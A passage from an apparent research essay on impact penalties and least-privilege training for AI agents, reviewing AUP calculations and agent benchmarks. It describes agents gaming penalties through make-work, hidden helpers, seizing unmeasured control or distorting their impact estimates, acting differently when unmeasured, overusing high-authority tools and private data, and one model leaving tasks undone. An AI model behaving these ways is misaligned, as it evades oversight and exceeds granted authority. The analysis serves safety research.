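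Turner and Armstrong drew opposite lessons from the history of the field. Turner would have been surprised if this problem proved fatal, because earlier objections to AUP had turned out to be fixable. Armstrong replied that people had also found ways to break each new impact measure, though he was somewhat surprised that the half of AUP that penalizes losses had survived. Neither record is strong evidence about the next attempt. At the end of the 2020 essay series that introduced own-goal AUP, Turner estimated a 25% chance that any simple formula would solve the problem of avoiding catastrophe.

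### Abilities the auxiliary goals miss

An agent can game AUP without a helper if the auxiliary goals don't measure what it gains. Suppose the dataset agent's auxiliary goals are restoring a file and processing another dataset. The agent could finish sooner by renting six more machines, or by taking control of the staff calendar so that people review its work first. Extra machines help with the second auxiliary goal, so AUP penalizes renting them. Controlling the calendar helps with neither goal, so AUP doesn't penalize it. The penalty will therefore lead an agent that compares the two plans to favour taking control of the calendar.

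More varied auxiliary goals would narrow this gap, but a capable agent would keep looking for whatever remained. Own-goal AUP closes the gap for abilities that serve the task, but it has the drawbacks described earlier. Neither change helps if the agent corrupts the measurement. Naiff and Goel point out that an agent estimates its impact with its own model of the world, so it has a reason to distort that model to lower the estimate. They found almost no research on this problem in impact measures.

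### Delegation weakens both penalties

The unused-resource penalty uses the record of what the agent itself acquired, and AUP uses what the agent itself could achieve. Both penalties can therefore be zero if a helper rents ten machines on its own account, leaves six idle and won't lend any of them.

*AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function* (2020) predicts that when resources are limited and the future is uncertain, an agent with a penalty that preserves its flexibility would build only helpers it can easily stop or redirect. The paper also mentions competitive situations in which an agent can win by creating a helper that nobody can stop. The prediction is plausible for a penalty on losses, because an obedient helper preserves the agent's abilities. But a penalty on gains favors disobedient helpers, because only obedient ones add to the agent's measured power.

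The other approach is to add a separate requirement for how helpers behave. Nayebi adopts a set of criteria under which anything the agent builds must also obey shutdown commands, and extends the proofs to agents that create other agents. The guarantee depends on the higher-ranked objectives as well as on AUP. Nayebi also proves that no general procedure can decide whether an arbitrary agent, once an attacker has modified it, will ever break the criteria, although checks over a limited number of steps remain feasible. A designer who tried to vet every possible helper would probably face the same problem. Stopping the agent from starting other programs without permission is easier, but neither penalty does this.

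### Subtracting both penalties

Since the two penalties fail in different places, a designer might subtract both:

$$R - \lambda_U P_U - \lambda_A P_A,$$

where $P_U$ is the unused-resource penalty and $P_A$ is the AUP penalty. Nobody appears to have tested this combination. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* comes closest in training, with its penalties on excess authority and on long or repetitive runs, but it has no term for what the agent could do next. Nayebi's five objectives include AUP but nothing about unused resources. What follows is therefore a calculation from the definitions.

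The table shows how many points each of the five plans for the dataset loses, first when the provider offers the machines only once and then when the agent can rent them at any time. Both cases use $\lambda_U = 10$ and $\lambda_A = 20$.

| Plan | Unused-resource charge | AUP charge, one offer | Total, one offer | AUP charge, open offer | Total, open offer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: rent 4, use 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
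| B: rent 10, use 4 | 6 | 10 | 16 | 0.7 | 6.7 |
| C: rent 10, use 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| D: rent 10, use 4, make-work on 6 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| E: rent 4, use 4, delete archive | 0 | 14 | 14 | 7.2 | 7.2 |

Each penalty covers a gap in the other. With a single offer, AUP penalizes the over-renting that the unused-resource penalty misses when make-work keeps the extra machines busy. With an open offer, AUP barely penalizes renting, but the unused-resource penalty applies to plan B's six idle machines.

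However, the penalties share some gaps. Suppose holding six spare machines is worth one extra point to the agent, perhaps as insurance, and plans A and D otherwise earn 10 points each. With a single offer, A scores 6 and D scores 1, so the agent rents only what it needs. With an open offer, A scores 9.7 and D scores 10.3, so the agent rents all ten machines and runs make-work on six of them. Rented machines are usually available at any time, so open offers are probably more common.

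Raising both weights doesn't solve the problem, because an agent can avoid both penalties by doing nothing. *RLVP* reports that when training used a penalty with no reward for the outcome, task success fell to zero in every run. The combined objective includes a task reward, but large enough weights would have the same effect.

### Where the two penalties conflict

When an agent returns something, the penalty on unused resources can fall while the AUP penalty rises. Suppose the agent took the single offer of ten machines, finds halfway through the task that it needs only four, and would receive a refund that shrinks steadily over time. Returning six machines lowers the unused-resource penalty by $0.3\lambda_U$, or 3 points, but AUP adds $0.2\lambda_A$, or 4 points, for the loss of ability, so the agent keeps them.

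The two penalties also conflict over scarce resources that the agent can use up. The robot with ten units of irreplaceable fuel needed only three. Burning the other seven for no purpose lowers its penalty for unused resources by $0.7\lambda_U$, or 7 points, but raises its AUP penalty from 0.1 to 0.33, which takes away about 4.7 points. The robot burns the fuel because it gains about 2.3 points overall.

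No choice of weights fixes both cases, because the agent returns the machines only if $\lambda_A$ is less than $1.5\lambda_U$, and the robot saves the fuel only if $\lambda_A$ is more than $3\lambda_U$. Other auxiliary goals would give different limits, and in some tasks the two ranges might overlap, but getting the machines returned always requires a lighter AUP penalty and getting the fuel saved a heavier one. Ranking the objectives strictly, as Nayebi does, wouldn't fix both cases either. If AUP ranked above the unused-resource penalty, the robot would save the fuel, but the agent would never return a machine.

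The fuel has a fairly simple solution, which is to leave irreplaceable consumables off the list of resources and let AUP deal with them. For returns, the designer can switch to a version of AUP that penalizes only increases in ability. Returning six machines then costs nothing under AUP and still earns the refund. The penalties for renting ten machines under the single offer and for disabling the off-switch remain. (The never-acted baseline would also encourage returns, but it brings back offsetting.)

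The increase-only version removes AUP's protection against damage. Plan E's AUP penalty falls from 0.7 to 0.2, the same as plan A's. Plan E earns one point more than A because deleting the archive saves time, so at $\lambda_A = 20$ it scores 7 against A's 6, and the agent deletes the archive. AUP would also no longer give the robot a reason to save its fuel, so taking fuel off the list would no longer be enough.

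A designer could recover much of this protection by penalizing only gains for the auxiliary goal that depends on the agent's machines, and only losses for the goals that depend on the archive and the fuel. Returning machines would then add no penalty, while deleting the archive would again give plan E a penalty of 0.7. But the designer would have to decide in advance which abilities the agent shouldn't gain and which things it shouldn't destroy, and a helper could still hide the gains.

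## Experiments that discourage excess authority in language-model agents

Nobody appears to have trained a language model with either penalty or with both together. Overman and Bayati used a formula similar to AUP's to steer a model's choices without changing the model. The closest training experiments concern excess authority, meaning permissions or privileged tools beyond what a task requires.

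Permissions suit such experiments because a researcher can offer an agent two tools that both do the job, one with far more authority than the other. Choosing the stronger tool is then clearly unnecessary, whereas people could disagree about how many machines a dataset needs. The permissions a task requires are also easier to work out for an agent than for an employee. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) points out that companies give employees permissions by job role because nobody could reissue them for every task. An agent's task arrives as text, so a program can read it and work out the permissions when it assigns the work. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) asks developers to limit an agent to the minimum permissions its current task requires and to adjust them as the task changes.

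### How often agents overreach

*When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) introduced ToolPrivBench, the benchmark that contains the 544 tasks described earlier, and tested eleven models on it. Each task has three ordinary tools and three high-authority ones. Two language models and then human reviewers checked that each of the six tools could complete the task by itself. An agent had five turns, and it failed if it used a high-authority tool before trying all three ordinary ones.

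Six of the eleven models failed in more than 30% of tasks. Failure rates ranged from 2.6% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 64.9% for Qwen3-8B, a small open model. Most failures began when an ordinary tool returned a temporary error. GPT-5.2 chose a high-authority tool first in 5 tasks, but switched to one in 13 tasks after trying one ordinary tool and in 35 after trying two. Parkinson and colleagues later ran some models with the errors removed. Qwen3-8B then used a high-authority tool in 8.1% of tasks, compared with premature use in 56.6% when the errors were present.

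Yang and colleagues found that training agents to refuse harmful requests did not reliably reduce premature high-authority use. The training method they tested, AgentAlign, cut one model's score for harmful behaviour from 67.4% to 10.5%, but its rate of premature high-authority use fell only from 68.8% to 62.5%. In a second model, harmful behaviour fell from 41.9% to 6.7%, while premature high-authority use rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. This makes sense, because a request to change an employee's manager is harmless, and the agent has to notice that one way of carrying it out uses excessive authority.

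*FORTIS* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models as agents that work from *skills*, written instructions that describe a kind of job and its limits. The models first had to pick the least powerful skill that could handle a request. They failed 35.5 to 52.7% of the time, mostly by picking one with too much authority. When they were given the right skill and had to choose tools within its limits, they failed 45.2 to 66.6% of the time. Every model failed at least 75% of the time when a broader tool was more convenient.

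Li and colleagues conclude that models treat written limits as advice. The second set of figures probably overstates the danger somewhat, because the scoring counts any tool outside the smallest sufficient set as excess, even a fairly harmless one. But Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in *OverAct*, where all seven models they tested retrieved more private data than the user's request authorized. Of the factors they measured, the specificity of the request best predicted the excess.

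### Showing agents what their tools can do

Perhaps agents use more authority than they need because they can't easily compare how much each tool has. In October 2026 Parkinson and colleagues ran eight models through ToolPrivBench under five conditions: no help, a label on each tool showing its privilege, an instruction to prefer the least powerful tool, both the labels and the instruction, and a control in which the labels gave typical response times.

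Privilege labels lowered the rate of premature high-authority use by up to 19.3 percentage points (for Qwen3.5-397B, as mentioned earlier). Response-time labels didn't lower it significantly for any model and raised it by 12.1 points for DeepSeek-v3.2, so the reduction came from the information about privilege. In a smaller test on two models, the privilege labels kept most of their effect when 30% of the label values were random. Designers therefore don't need precise labels, but the result also suggests that an agent would follow a falsified label.

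The drop overstates the improvement because the benchmark stops counting a high-authority call as premature once the agent has tried each ordinary tool once, although every ordinary tool would have worked on a second call. Many agents tried the three ordinary tools, got three errors and then used a high-authority tool. For Qwen3.5-397B, this delayed use rose by 15.1 points, which cancelled most of the drop in premature use. For DeepSeek-v3.2, premature use fell by 12.9 points and delayed use rose by 21.3, so the labels increased its total use of high-authority tools.

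A better measure is the share of tasks that an agent completed without any high-authority tool:

| Model | No help | Labels | Instruction | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 6.4% | 5.0% | 11.0% | 12.7% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 11.8% | 14.0% | 24.4% | 31.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 69.1% | 41.4% | 63.4% | 51.8% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 3.9% | 5.7% | 18.8% | 30.7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 5.5% | 14.2% | 19.9% | 30.7% |
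| Qwen3.5-397B | 18.8% | 21.5% | 39.5% | 51.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 50.9% | 52.4% | 68.9% | 65.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 11.9% | 14.7% | 30.0% | 20.0% |

The instruction had a larger effect than the labels on every model, probably because it also told the agent to retry a failed tool. Claude's figures were low for a different reason than the other models' figures. It usually tried each ordinary tool once, then stopped and reported the errors, which is safe but leaves the task undone. Llama often called tools that didn't exist, and did so more often when given labels.

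### Rewarding restraint on ToolPrivBench

Yang and colleagues went further and trained three small models to prefer ordinary tools. Each model first imitated 1,994 examples of good conduct, then practised on 1,199 new tasks by reinforcement learning, in which training makes actions that earned a high reward more likely. Apart from a small adjustment for length and efficiency, the reward was:

| What the agent does | Reward |
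|---|---|
| Completes the task with ordinary tools only | 1 |
| Tries all the ordinary tools, then uses a high-authority one | 0.3 |
| Uses a high-authority tool before that | −1 |
| Anything else | 0.1 |

Premature high-authority use by Qwen3-8B fell from 64.9% to 27.0%. The other two models ended at 39.7% and 18.9%. The models mostly kept their general ability. One model's score on a tool-selection test fell by 3.3 points, and no other score fell by more than 2. A model that started reinforcement learning without the imitation stage soon earned almost no reward.

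Some of this improvement may again come from agents delaying their use of powerful tools. An agent still gets a reward of 0.3 if it tries everything once and then chooses a powerful tool, and the benchmark doesn't count that as a failure.

### A penalty on six kinds of authority

ToolPrivBench sorts tools into two groups, but a real command can be harmless or dangerous depending on what the agent does with it. In *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents*, published in August 2026, Alexander Tu and Michael Tu therefore score each action. Their agents type commands into a computer terminal and call outside services through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to tools. Every action $a$ gets six scores between 0 and 1:

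$$\mathbf z(a) = (z_1, z_2, \dots, z_6).$$

In order, the scores cover changing data, running code, reaching outside the environment, reading sensitive data, affecting a wide area, and leaving changes that outlast the operation. A program called the broker scores the action from the text of the command before it runs, and again from its observed effects afterwards. The broker keeps the higher score for each kind of authority, and an attempt still counts if the broker blocks the command.

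At the end of the task, the program takes the highest score that the agent reached on each of the six, which gives a vector $\mathbf z_\tau$ for the whole run. It compares this with the *sufficient-authority envelope* $\mathbf z_{\text{req}}$, a reviewed allowance for that task. The excess is

$$\Delta = \max(\mathbf z_\tau - \mathbf z_{\text{req}},\ \mathbf 0),$$

with the maximum taken separately for each kind of authority. Suppose the task is to read a bug report and propose a fix, with an allowance of 0 for writing and 0.2 for scope. An agent that edits the program itself might score 0.6 for writing and 0.3 for scope. Its excess is then 0.6 and 0.1. A second edit of the same kind would leave $\Delta$ unchanged, because $\Delta$ depends only on the highest scores. Tu and Tu partly make up for this with a capped charge for excess at each step.

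The agent's reward combines eight terms, three that raise it and five that lower it:

$$R = (0.60S + 0.20E + 0.10H) - (0.75B + 0.20P + 0.12F_r + 0.05U + 0.05F_u).$$

$S$ is success at the task, and $E$ is whether the agent gathered enough evidence for its answer. $P$ is the excess-authority penalty, which includes an extra penalty for reading secrets. $U$ covers long or repetitive runs, and $H$ rewards the agent for correctly handing a problem to a person. $B$ measures how serious any blocked action was, $F_u$ marks malformed or unsupported actions, and $F_r$ marks forbidden reads.

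An agent that succeeds with good evidence earns 0.80. If $P$ were 1, overreaching would reduce that by 0.20, so an agent that could succeed only by overreaching would still do much better than one that failed. A blocked action with $B = 1$ subtracts 0.75, nearly the whole reward for the task, so the strongest deterrent applies to actions the broker would have stopped anyway. Tu and Tu chose the weights by hand and didn't try removing terms, so nobody knows how much of the effect came from $P$.

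Tu and Tu's penalty applies when an agent *exercises* authority it doesn't need. If the coding assistant with forty tools uses only the two it needs, an unused-resource penalty applies to the other 38, while Tu and Tu's penalty is zero. If the assistant also uses a powerful tool it doesn't need, the unused-resource penalty falls and theirs rises. Their penalty also differs from AUP because it has no term that measures what the agent could do next. The score for persistent changes comes closest, since a new account or background program might give the agent lasting power, but that score would apply to any other lasting change too.

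### What the training achieved

Tu and Tu trained Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, on 1,500 tasks, with eight attempts at each and no imitation stage. The training method compares the rewards of the eight attempts and makes the actions in the better ones more likely. They then tested the model on 500 other tasks, with several attempts at each, for a total of 2,896 runs. A run counted as a *safe success* if the agent completed the task with enough evidence, left everything in the right state and committed no reportable excess of authority.

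Safe success rose from 64.36% of runs with the untrained model to 98.48% with the trained one. Successful runs that involved excess authority fell from 132 (4.56% of all runs) to 23 (0.79%). The rise in safe success mostly reflects greater competence. Of the 988 additional safe successes, 879 came from completing more tasks and 109 from the fall in excess authority. The penalty may also have helped the model complete more tasks, but a reward for success alone might have produced most of those 879 successes.

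The result also comes from the best of three training runs, which differed only in their random seed. On a subset of 206 tasks, the three runs reached 85.98%, 97.63% and 86.29% safe success, an average of 90.0%, compared with 61.65% before training. Tu and Tu selected the second run for its score on this subset, then reported its score on all 500 tasks, which include those 206. Training helped in every run, but a designer who trained once should expect a score closer to 86% than to 98%.

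On the 206 familiar tasks, the selected model's safe success rate stayed at 97.63% without the instruction about least privilege. With a one-line prompt, the rate was 97.39%, but successful runs with excess authority doubled from 0.73% to 1.46%.

On ToolPrivBench, the same training made no difference. Tu and Tu then trained the model on 400 more tasks, half of them modelled on ToolPrivBench and half repeated from the original set. For ToolPrivBench, the table gives the rate of premature high-authority use:

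| Test | Untrained | After 1,500 tasks | After 400 more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe success on the 500 tasks | 64.4% | 98.5% | 98.8% |
| ToolPrivBench | 45.2% | 45.0% | 38.1% |
| ToolPrivBench with a least-privilege instruction | 41.2% | 37.9% | 26.7% |

The extra training worked very well on tasks written in the same style. On one type of task, where a broader tool is tempting because it is easier, safe successes rose from 8 of 64 runs to all 64. On the benchmark without the instruction, the gain was only 7 points.

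### What a penalty teaches

Suppose a designer trains the dataset agent with an unused-resource penalty. Before training it rented ten machines and used four, and afterwards it leaves no machine idle. The penalty may have removed a taste for acquisition, or taught a habit that belongs to the training tasks. It may also have taught the agent to look busy with make-work. To tell these apart, the designer would have to count what the agent acquires as well as what it leaves idle, and then try it on something unfamiliar, such as a task in which it can collect passwords:

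| What the agent learned | The dataset task | The password task |
|---|---|---|
| Less taste for acquisition | Rents four machines | Takes only the passwords it needs |
| A habit tied to the training tasks | Rents four machines | Takes as many passwords as before |
| To look busy | Rents ten and runs make-work on six | Takes every password and uses each once |

The password task should offer a real advantage to an agent that takes extra passwords, since otherwise restraint is little evidence of anything. The designer should also repeat the task after truthfully telling the agent that nobody is measuring its resources. An agent that holds back only when someone is measuring would fail this second test even though it passed the first.

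*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* gives the general reason for such tests, which is that several quite different motives can lead to behaviour that training rewards. A companion piece, *clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, adds that agents which behave identically in training may behave very differently in use.

Tu and Tu held back 200 tasks from families that were absent from training, including unfamiliar messaging services and fake external data. The trained model achieved safe success in all 1,020 runs on these tasks, compared with 689 for the untrained model. In tasks that planted a tempting secret, the trained model never took it, while the untrained model did so 79 times. These results rule out the possibility that the model had merely memorized what to do in each type of task. But the held-back tasks used the same broker, sandbox and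 kind of checks as the training tasks, and the model's restraint disappeared on ToolPrivBench, which did not share that setup.

The trained model's restraint looks to be mostly a habit, though a fairly broad one. The only sign of something more general is that the least-privilege instruction lowered premature high-authority use by 7.2 points in the trained model, compared with 4.0 in the untrained one. The model may have learned how to show restraint but not that it should do so everywhere. Yang and colleagues' results are open to a similar doubt. In both their training and their test, an ordinary tool fails on the first call and works on the second, so a model could do well by learning to retry a failed tool.

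Habits can also be limited to narrower contexts. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) describes a model built so that its behaviour could depend on which of two short strings of text preceded a question. Reinforcement learning with one string reduced performance with the other to zero, although the questions were identical. Because the researchers built the model to fail in this way, the experiment shows that such failures are possible but provides little evidence of how common they are.

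These experiments are not good evidence about whether a penalty can remove a motive to acquire resources or authority, because it isn't clear that the models had one before training. They mostly used high-authority tools when something broke, which looks more like taking a shortcut. *SysAdmin* found unprompted power-seeking in at most about 5% of cases, although its measure detected the behaviour every time the researchers explicitly prompted for it. To test whether a penalty can remove such a motive, researchers would probably have to train a model to hoard first.

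These experiments also don't test for make-work. Tu and Tu's penalty gives an agent no reason to do it, because using more authority never lowers the penalty and long runs incur a small extra one. An unused-resource penalty does give an agent a reason, but training can reinforce only behaviour that the agent tries. An agent that never happens to run pointless jobs on idle machines during training won't learn to do so, even if the reward would have been large.

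This is close to a warning that Turner gave in 2022, two years after proposing own-goal AUP. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever patterns of thought and action led to reward, and Turner argued that it need not produce an agent whose goal is reward. A robot rewarded for putting rubbish in a bin may come to care about rubbish and bins, and not about reward. Turner has since added a note to the essay on own-goal AUP, saying that treating reward functions as specifying goals is a misconception.

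Turner's warning applies to every calculation of which plan an agent "would choose" at a given $\lambda$. Those calculations are correct for an agent that maximizes its penalized reward. For a trained agent, they identify which behaviour training would strengthen if it occurred. In 2025 Turner qualified the argument, arguing that language models have already learned what reward is before reinforcement learning starts, so training could strengthen thoughts about getting it. Turner now considers reward-seeking more likely than in 2022. An agent can learn make-work whether or not it seeks reward, since it needs only to have found that it tends to succeed when machines are busy.

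An unused-resource penalty could also teach an agent to seek resources, the opposite of what the designer intended. An agent that rents ten machines and finds good uses for all of them earns the highest reward, so training strengthens both the renting and the using. Turner has argued that when agents earn reward for tasks that require gaining power, there is a decent chance that they come to seek it for themselves. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) gives a simple example in which a reward function that places even slight value on a means leads to very bad results, as measured by the real goal. The example concerns reward functions inferred from people, but an agent that had come to value machines for their own sake would make the same mistake, and it could avoid the penalty by keeping them all busy.
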